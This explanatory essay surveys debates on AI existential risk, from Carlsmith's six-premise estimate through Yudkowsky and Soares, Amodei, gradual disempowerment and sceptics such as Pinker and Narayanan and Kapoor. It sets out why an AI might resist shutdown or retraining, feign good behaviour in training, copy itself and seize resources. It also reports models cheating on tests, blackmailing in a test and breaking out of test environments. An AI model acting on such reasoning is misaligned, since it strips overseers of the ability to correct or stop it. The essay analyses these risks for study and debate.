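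### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the takeover argument requires a machine that plans, but not one that is conscious or hates people. Planning matters because some things are useful for almost any plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

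Suppose a system will achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if people switch it off, and there is a 30% chance they will. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected total is 70 units. If it can rule out a shutdown by giving up 5 units, its expected total is 95. Resisting shutdown gives the higher total whether the units are proofs, sales or cured patients.

Nick Bostrom, building on work by Steve Omohundro, argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek five things: survival, greater intelligence, better technology, more resources, and protection against changes to its goals. For example, a system that has the goal of proving theorems will prove fewer if its developers retrain it to write poetry, so it has reason to resist retraining. This idea is called instrumental convergence because systems with different goals converge on the same means.

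The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives perhaps the most careful version of the argument. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get past the barricades. This is only a toy example, and the researchers seem to have designed the game to see whether agents would learn to use tools.

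Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as a prediction that could turn out false. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might wrongly cut power to one town in every storm without trying to get more computing power or to stop engineers from fixing it. This fault could kill people, but it would not threaten humanity's future.

A system may also do better by cooperating if it expects engineers to catch any resistance and retrain it. Carlsmith thinks people make similar calculations. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort rarely pays, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system that cooperates while it is weak may therefore behave differently once power is easy to get. Carlsmith's argument depends on how useful power is, so it doesn't assume that AI would share people's evolved desire for power, which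 is the assumption Pinker and others object to.

### Goals that nobody chose

A system with exactly the right goals would seek only the power people wanted it to have. The takeover argument therefore also requires a reason to expect that training will fail to produce those goals.

Training an AI on users' approval can produce flattery, and training on other measures of success can also produce behavior that developers didn't intend. Carlsmith mentions an AI that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, which learned from people's ratings, moved a robot hand so that it only appeared to grasp an object. Such tricks are easy to spot in weak systems, but they would be much harder to spot if the system were designing a financial strategy that its raters couldn't follow.

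Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because a system can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system that looks for green arrows will score as well as one that looks for exits. Its developers will learn the difference only when the arrow is somewhere else. Similarly, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sex, status and safety, and many use contraception. In one computer simulation, creatures that had evolved to hide from predators in trees became so attached to trees that, after reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

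A very capable system would probably understand what its developers meant, but it may not share their goals, just as a salesman can understand exactly what a customer wants without wanting it for her. A system with other goals might use its understanding to behave well in training so that people would release it and give it more power.

Carlsmith says that nobody knows how often training will produce such goals, and he discusses several ways to prevent it. Developers could search for situations that expose bad goals, or learn to read goals from a model's internal activity, much as Kirk and colleagues located a pattern for seeking relationships. They could also give systems short-term goals, since one that cares only about the next hour has little reason to accumulate power, but people will want AI to run factories and experiments that last for years.

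### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith combines these ideas in an argument about what will happen by 2070. In 2021, he used his own judgement to estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
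| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
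| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Highly capable" means better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith doubts the second premise a little because collections of specialised tools that don't plan might do everything people need. This looks less likely than it did in 2021 because companies now run agents on long tasks.

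He gives the third premise only 40% because developers just need a system that doesn't seek power under the conditions it actually meets, rather than under all possible conditions, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. Most companies also have good reasons not to release a system that might act against them. But some are less careful than others, and competition may push the careful ones to take the same risks.

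Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning before anything does a trillion dollars of damage, though people may not respond well enough. Damage on that scale is still far short of the loss of all human control, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A system seeking power could steal money, copy itself onto other computers, pay or deceive people into working for it, and take over automated factories or weapons. But it might need equipment that is hard to hide, and people would try to stop it, perhaps with AI of their own.

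Humanity could lose control without dying out. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extinction needs a further argument, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. Carlsmith's last premise is that permanently losing control to AI would be an existential catastrophe. He leaves a 5% chance that it wouldn't be, because a future run by AI might turn out well. He thinks it may one day be right to share power with AI, but wants people to choose that knowingly.

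Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Changing just two of them can move the result a long way. Someone who thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith does, and a disaster harder to contain, might raise both of the 40% figures to 80%, which gives about 21%. Lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. A reader in 2026 who regards the first two premises as certain, and changes nothing else, gets 9.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

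Long chains of premises can mislead because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to his earlier numbers. The method also misses catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. On the other hand, he points out that the people he talks to most about these risks already worry about them. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

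### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think loss of control is the default outcome. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for decades, and Soares is its president.

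Carlsmith's table helps to show how much more they have to establish. Suppose superintelligence already exists. Even if each of the last four premises had a probability of 95%, the result would be only 81%, so anyone who is nearly sure of disaster must be nearly sure of every step. (Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation, because it encourages people to be too timid about each step.)

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on training almost always failing to give AI the goals its developers intended. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and the book predicts that the resulting systems will have "weird, strange, alien preferences". Few such preferences would be best satisfied by keeping people alive and free, especially since people use land and energy and could build a rival superintelligence.

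The argument also depends on the AI winning a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this conflict to chess, where computer programs now easily beat the best humans. An amateur who plays a strong program knows he will lose, even though he can't predict its moves. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. A new superintelligence would start without an army or factories, and it might have to wait for the results of experiments, as biologists do in Amodei's account. The length of the delay would depend partly on how many robots and automated laboratories people had already built.

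Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that humanity get no second chance. They think safety methods developed on weaker systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to overpower humanity, as a space probe has to work once nobody can reach it to repair it. Carlsmith is more hopeful that AI will fail in serious but survivable ways first, and that people will respond with new rules and better methods. His reasons for concern about each step don't justify near certainty about all of them, even when combined with the chess comparison. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think people could avoid extinction by deciding not to build superintelligence, and both call for an immediate halt.

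### Amodei's answer to the pessimists

In January 2026, Amodei followed *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He asks the reader to imagine that his "country of geniuses", with 50 million inhabitants, appears in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to worry that it might be hostile, help terrorists, or be used by a dictator or a company to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put most people out of work or change the world too fast for anyone to cope.

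Amodei rejects the view that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do, since models have already deceived people and cheated in tests. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks people who make this claim mistake a neat argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI underestimate how often such arguments about it turn out wrong. In his view, the claim depends on the assumption that a system pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, but real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these characters, and it can teach a model how to behave as well as what to achieve.

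Amodei finds a more modest argument convincing. Training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it will be persistent and destructive, and in a sufficiently capable system it could threaten everyone. A model might decide that humanity deserves to die for how people treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively. He favours limited rules now and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears.

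Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wants a thousand paperclips, a million staples and as many clocks as possible will soon have enough paperclips and staples, and will then turn everything else into clocks. This answers the objection about a single goal, but not all of Amodei's argument. A humanlike character may have scruples as well as goals, and a system that refuses to kill people won't kill them to make more clocks.

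Other critics object, more seriously, that Amodei reasons from present models to very different ones. If AI takes over AI research, decades of progress might happen in a year or so, and nobody knows whether scruples learned from human writing would survive it. A system trained on long tasks and rewarded only for success might gradually lose any scruples that got in the way. The critics also dislike Amodei calling some pessimists "quasi-religious", since careful people, including some at his own company, think the danger is high.

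### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if Amodei's hopes come true and every AI system does what its owner wants. As AI replaces people, they could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

People deliberately influence institutions by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay workers, whose spending then determines what companies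 produce. If AI does the work, most national income no longer goes to workers.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others, but AI may eventually do those too. Competition would then push companies to use it, because they can copy a trained system in minutes and it doesn't need a pension or sleep. Expecting AI to take over a job could also help make that happen, even before AI is good enough at the work. A student who expects machines to read X-rays will not spend years training as a radiologist, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will have to rely on the machines.

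Companies could stay in business even if nobody had wages to spend, because companies and governments can sell to one another. Such an economy could grow for a long time by building data centres, power stations and weapons.

Culture could drift away from human interests in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief after it had no human followers left.

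### From automated work to political influence

An imaginary country's government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from people's work and spending and $20 billion from company profits. Companies then replace most of their workers with AI. Goods become cheaper, profits rise sharply and the government's revenue doubles to $200 billion, of which only $20 billion comes from people's work and spending. The government pays everyone a basic income. Nobody has done anything wrong, and most people may be better off.

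Before the change, a strike that halved people's contribution would have cost the government 40% of its revenue. It would now cost 5%. AI companies supply most of the other revenue, so a minister who wants to keep the hospitals open will listen to them first. She also has less reason to spend money on schools, since the economy no longer depends on educated workers. People have lost their economic power over the government and now depend on it for their income, which gives it economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues say that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state.

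Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This evidence supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Norway has become rich from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one long before it found any. Today's democracies might be just as resilient, but Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to staff its offices and its army, and AI could remove that need. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated police wouldn't depend on their obedience.

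People might remain comfortable while having less and less say in how they are governed. In a worse outcome, companies run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford food or housing, even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Each step could pass the tests used to integrate AI carefully. A trial of the basic income might well show that people are healthier and less anxious, and a trial of automated tax offices might show shorter queues, but neither would measure whether the government still needed its citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that managing this risk depends in large part on how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. That is sensible advice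 about poverty, but meeting people's needs doesn't restore their influence.

### Shares, votes and advisers

One reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies instead of wages, either through their own savings or a public fund. Shareholders would have a say in what the companies did. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison by Beren Millidge with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after twenty years the family will be 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy will have fallen by 93%. A fund that owned part of every company could keep up with the economy, as long as people didn't spend too much of the returns. But shares have value only if courts and police enforce shareholders' rights, so shareholders would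 still depend on the state.

People could also still vote. Politicians seek pensioners' support even though pensioners do little paid work, but those countries still depend on other people's work and consent, which makes it risky for a government to cancel an election. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as AI drafts the laws, advises the politicians who pass them and shapes what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power might not help if AI had already changed what they wanted.

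Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that everyone could have an aligned AI adviser as capable as any company's. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. An honest adviser could warn people of the danger while there was still time to act, but the warning wouldn't remove the incentives. A factory owner's adviser may correctly tell her that she will lose to her rivals unless she replaces her staff, while each worker's adviser correctly tells him that he can't prevent it alone. Even if all the advisers serve their users faithfully, the result may be one that nobody wanted. The advisers could try to negotiate an agreement for everyone, but it would have to cover other countries too, because countries that kept people in charge might fall behind those that didn't.

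These answers show that the replies are incomplete, but they don't show that disempowerment would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to take them back, and that the loss of control becomes existential only when they have no realistic way to do so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people are displaced. If millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, they might elect a government that shut down the data centres while it still could. A slower change would give them less reason to act at any one moment.

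Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They propose higher taxes on AI revenue and a legal duty to keep humans in charge of critical decisions, but they expect such rules mainly to buy time, because companies will gain by evading them. They also suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand, so that voters can see their influence shrinking while they still have some.

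## The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Joseph Carlsmith got his estimate of about 5% by multiplying six probabilities, so if any one of them is close to zero, the estimate is too. Most people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely try to show that one of the steps is improbable, but they disagree about which one. Steven Pinker doubts both that superintelligence is a coherent idea and that a clever machine would want power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread too slowly to escape human control. Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and the founders of the company Mechanize think AI learns human values fairly easily in training.

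### Is intelligence one thing?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone. In September 2026, annoyed by Pinker's remarks on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward put-downs more than truth. He also repeated his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Alexander soon answered the letter, and Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November.

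In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls an earlier argument over email in 2022 about the language model GPT-3. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

Pinker complains that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power. He says they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on one line, then extend it to a machine that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Hanania, a writer who has discussed the question with Pinker, suggests that long arguments over IQ may have primed people to imagine a single scale for humans, animals and machines.

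Alexander replies that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, or to expect GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off one day, but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability. He also recalls that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that the models of the day couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 later could.

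Alexander's other evidence is statistical. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. Alexander says researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He also cites a study of AI models by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which he says one factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. If one factor explains 80% of the variation in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between the tests is 0.8, so a model's score in translation would be a good guide to its score in programming.

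This may just be because newer models have had more data and computing power, which improve nearly everything. Alexander can accept that, because his argument depends only on abilities continuing to rise together. But the factor is based on tests that people can write and mark, so it is weaker evidence about skills that are hard to score, such as running a company or winning a war.

Alexander agrees that AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others, but he doesn't expect this to last. If a system is three times as good as people at mathematics and half as good at running a laboratory, doubling both abilities would make it six times as good at mathematics and equal to people in the laboratory. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper that argued no machine could be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. Words like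 "big" are vague in close cases, but a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander's argument is stronger in this part of the exchange. Pinker doesn't have to believe in a single scale of intelligence to worry about a system that beats people at science, strategy and hacking, and Carlsmith's definition of highly capable AI requires no more than that.

Pinker's point about observation is stronger, and Amodei also makes it when listing what would limit a country of geniuses. Mathematics is an exception because a proof needs no experiments. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified on 23 November. Three days later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treated it as settled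 and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even if the proof is right, it doesn't show that a machine could design a working virus by thought alone. Finding a flaw in a computer system is more like mathematics, since an AI can test its ideas immediately.

### Would a clever machine want power?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. People often want to dominate others because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers can build a machine without that history. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, complained that he had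 overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI have long said a machine could kill us without malice.

*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, raises a better objection. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for dismissing the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The essay argues that the answer affects what an AI will do, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if AI comes to have real intentions.

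Stockfish plays chess as if it wanted to win, and that is enough to beat any human. But it has never tried to stop a losing opponent from unplugging the computer, because it plans only chess moves. The danger from an AI system therefore depends on how much of the world its plans cover. Consciousness might affect that, but so does the job people give the system. An agent that has to keep a factory running for a year must plan for power cuts and interfering managers, whether or not it is conscious.

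Pinker also thinks the doom stories require people to be brilliant enough to build an almost all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. This was a fair point in 2018. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the September letter, reports that he has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second concession may weaken his case more, because his confidence rests partly on engineers being careful.

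He does take some dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents with too few constraints. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, legal accountability and human control, and thinks talk of doom doesn't help with any of these. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

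### Pinker's November reply

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty while covering the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds people too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario, and that it was about six weeks away when he wrote. This is a little unfair, because the killing doesn't come until 2030 and, as he admits, the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

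According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working, which is a good reason to doubt that anything like present systems would attack suddenly. But in the story Pinker quotes from, the AI waits until it has its own factories and power, which people let it build because life is going so well. The insurance lasts only as long as people make the chips and supply the electricity, and both Amodei and Altman hope that robots will take over many of those jobs.

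Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likewise says that AI researchers are assigning numbers to something they have no framework for estimating. These critics may be right that the numbers are too precise, but someone who calls a scenario preposterous is also estimating its probability, and leaving out the number doesn't make the estimate better founded.

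Some sceptics about catastrophe still grant that AI is very powerful, as the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan does. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces him as someone who has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Kaplan nevertheless calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that comes from science fiction, and ranks it with an alien invasion. The comparison is weak because several large companies are trying to build more powerful AI, while none is trying to bring aliens here.

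If Pinker is right that intelligence can't achieve nearly as much as people imagine, a takeover is much less likely. But so are the medical advances Amodei hopes for, because his hopes rely on the same extrapolation. Pinker's argument about motives weakens those hopes less, since a machine without ambitions could still help to cure cancer. It might also help a terrorist who asked it to, which is one of the dangers Pinker takes seriously.

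### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will become very capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what a system can do in a laboratory matters less than diffusion, the process in which someone turns a new method into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Diffusion has usually taken decades. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The large gains came some forty years later, when owners redesigned factories to use many small motors.

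They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also warn that adoption figures can mislead. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

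Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how much it can change the world around it. Training makes a system capable, but its power also depends on what people connect it to. A superb financial adviser with no access to a bank account can't steal anything. They therefore expect people to stay in control by fairly ordinary means, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and fitting the equivalent of a circuit breaker. They think this kind of supervision will make up more and more of human work. Businesses also have good reason not to trust a system that keeps misbehaving, so it should fail in small jobs long before anyone gives it a large one.

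They also doubt that AI will outclass people at everything as it has at chess. In forecasting elections, for example, they expect trained teams of people to do about as well as AI, since so much depends on chance. Alexander counts political forecasting among the skills that improve with each generation of models, but improvement alone doesn't contradict them, because a system could keep getting better and still run into the same limit as the best human forecasters.

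Because nobody can foresee every misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters are a better defence than training the model to refuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one failure could then harm everybody. Resilience works well against fraud and most cyberattacks, but less well against an existential catastrophe, from which by definition people don't recover. Better vaccines or hospital ventilation might still keep an engineered disease from becoming an existential catastrophe.

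The two have since explained that they consider electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides said that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that "strong AGI", meaning AI with very general human-level abilities, would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the next few years. They therefore still disagree largely about how soon strong AGI could do so.

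### Adoption in 2026

AI has spread quickly where one person can try a program and see whether it works. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users to about 800 million during 2025, and Singal writes that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise agents instead of writing code themselves. Medicine has changed much more slowly, as the years of trials for rentosertib show. Both speeds fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which never ruled out rapid use of easy tools.

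AI research is a harder case for them. A company that builds a better model can use it the same day to help build the next one, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. In November 2026, METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI is accelerating this research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people brought their forecasts forward as a result, and that he sees a real chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thinks people have changed their minds too much, and tells readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029. But if the acceleration continued, superintelligence could appear in a few data centres while most offices were still learning to use earlier software.

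The distinction between capability and power also assumes that people decide how much power a system gets. In the summer of 2026, models broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems without anyone's permission. One breach was of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, regards it as a mundane danger that the companies make worse by worrying about a "machine god". If he is right, the remedy is the ordinary security that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Still, a model that is good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, so capability can turn into power.

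People can be optimistic about survival without expecting slow change. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks AI probably won't kill us, but he expects it to bring change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster (Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*).

If AI diffuses slowly, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. This makes a sudden takeover less likely but does little to rule out gradual disempowerment, which happens through diffusion as one employer after another replaces people. Slow diffusion would also delay the benefits. If hospitals take forty years to reorganise, a cure that depends on those changes would come too late for a patient who needs it within ten.

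### Do trained systems absorb human values?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope argue that developers have much more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can inspect and change every number inside it, and can test it in thousands of invented situations without it remembering any of them. Belrose and Pope also think values are easier to learn than dangerous skills. Human writing is full of judgements about fairness and cruelty, and children understand basic morality, while very few adults could plan the overthrow of a government. They therefore expect an AI to learn human values before it can overpower anyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

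They were right that language models would understand ordinary morality. But a model can understand what people value without caring about it, and researchers who can inspect a model's billions of numbers may still not know what they mean. One of Pope's collaborators is also much less confident than he was. Alex Turner, who worked with Pope on a theory of how training forms values, thinks technical research on alignment is going better than expected, but Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner puts the chance of doom at 25%. Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract, so some of his worry may be about what people will do with AI that obeys them.

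Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most direct attack on Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, as Amodei does. They first object to the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime, so it has only loose control over what the animal wants. Gradient descent, the method that trains language models, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to how a person learns. They argue that "you do get what you train for", just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

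The writer Robert Wright disagrees. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, he argues that training a large language model resembles evolution as much as learning. The comparison has some merit. A baby is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, but a language model starts with random numbers, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

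The lending example also proves less than Barnett and colleagues want. Medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin. Their bankers had absorbed the rule but had also learned how to make money, so they disguised interest as a fee for changing currency. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and got a model that sought approval, so developers may regret what they train for even when the training works.

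Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples of alien behaviour by real models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitic rants. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human, and rare. They seem right that the behaviour isn't alien. But one reader of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that people want different things too, and that a superintelligent person with selfish wishes could also cause a disaster. Humanlike values are reassuring only if they are those of a decent person with a great deal of power, and there are few historical examples of such people.

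### How much does good behaviour prove?

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can learn little from friendly behaviour, since companies train models until they act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone. She might be, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

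A job applicant might be a better comparison. If somebody has coached him for months to sound honest, the employer learns less from his sounding honest in the interview. How much less depends on how honest a dishonest applicant could sound after the same coaching.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding bad goals, and that a safe model passes our tests 99% of the time. If a model with bad goals is poor at deception and would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that ours is safe from 50% to about 91%. If it is good at deception and would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to about 51%. Good behaviour is therefore decent evidence that a weak system is safe, but it becomes worse evidence as systems get better at deception, so both sides could be right about different generations of AI.

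Barnett and colleagues also deny that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. Cars and planes became safer because engineers tried them, found faults and fixed them, and language models have become easier to control in the same way. They think AI will pass through a long middle stage when, like Microsoft, it is too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. Developers could learn a lot during that stage. They compare AI development to using genetic engineering to produce smarter and smarter humans, which would give people many chances to notice a problem. But each human generation takes twenty years or more, and if AI speeds up its own development, the middle stage could be over in months.

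### The charge of untestability

Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, because the pair can treat a model's bad behavior as confirmation and its good behavior as possible pretense. They say the pair didn't foresee that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, then claimed that their theory had allowed for it all along. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be proved wrong until it is too late to matter. They call the method closer to theology than to science. Pinker had made a similar complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), about long chains of abstract reasoning that add one dubious assumption after another.

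A reader on the forum replied that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so people may have only logical arguments to go on beforehand. He added that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof, but a weak defence of near certainty, because an argument that nobody can check deserves less confidence than one that has survived attempts to refute it.

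Other critics say that the predictions were testable and failed. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes Casey Mock's view that they have been "nearly without exception, wrong". That can't be true of the predictions that Barnett and colleagues call untestable. Mock seems to be thinking mostly of politics, where people who warned about AI expected governments and companies to respond sensibly. Some of them have predicted AI's abilities well, such as Alexander, who said in 2022 that larger models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes, but predicting AI's abilities is different from predicting its goals.

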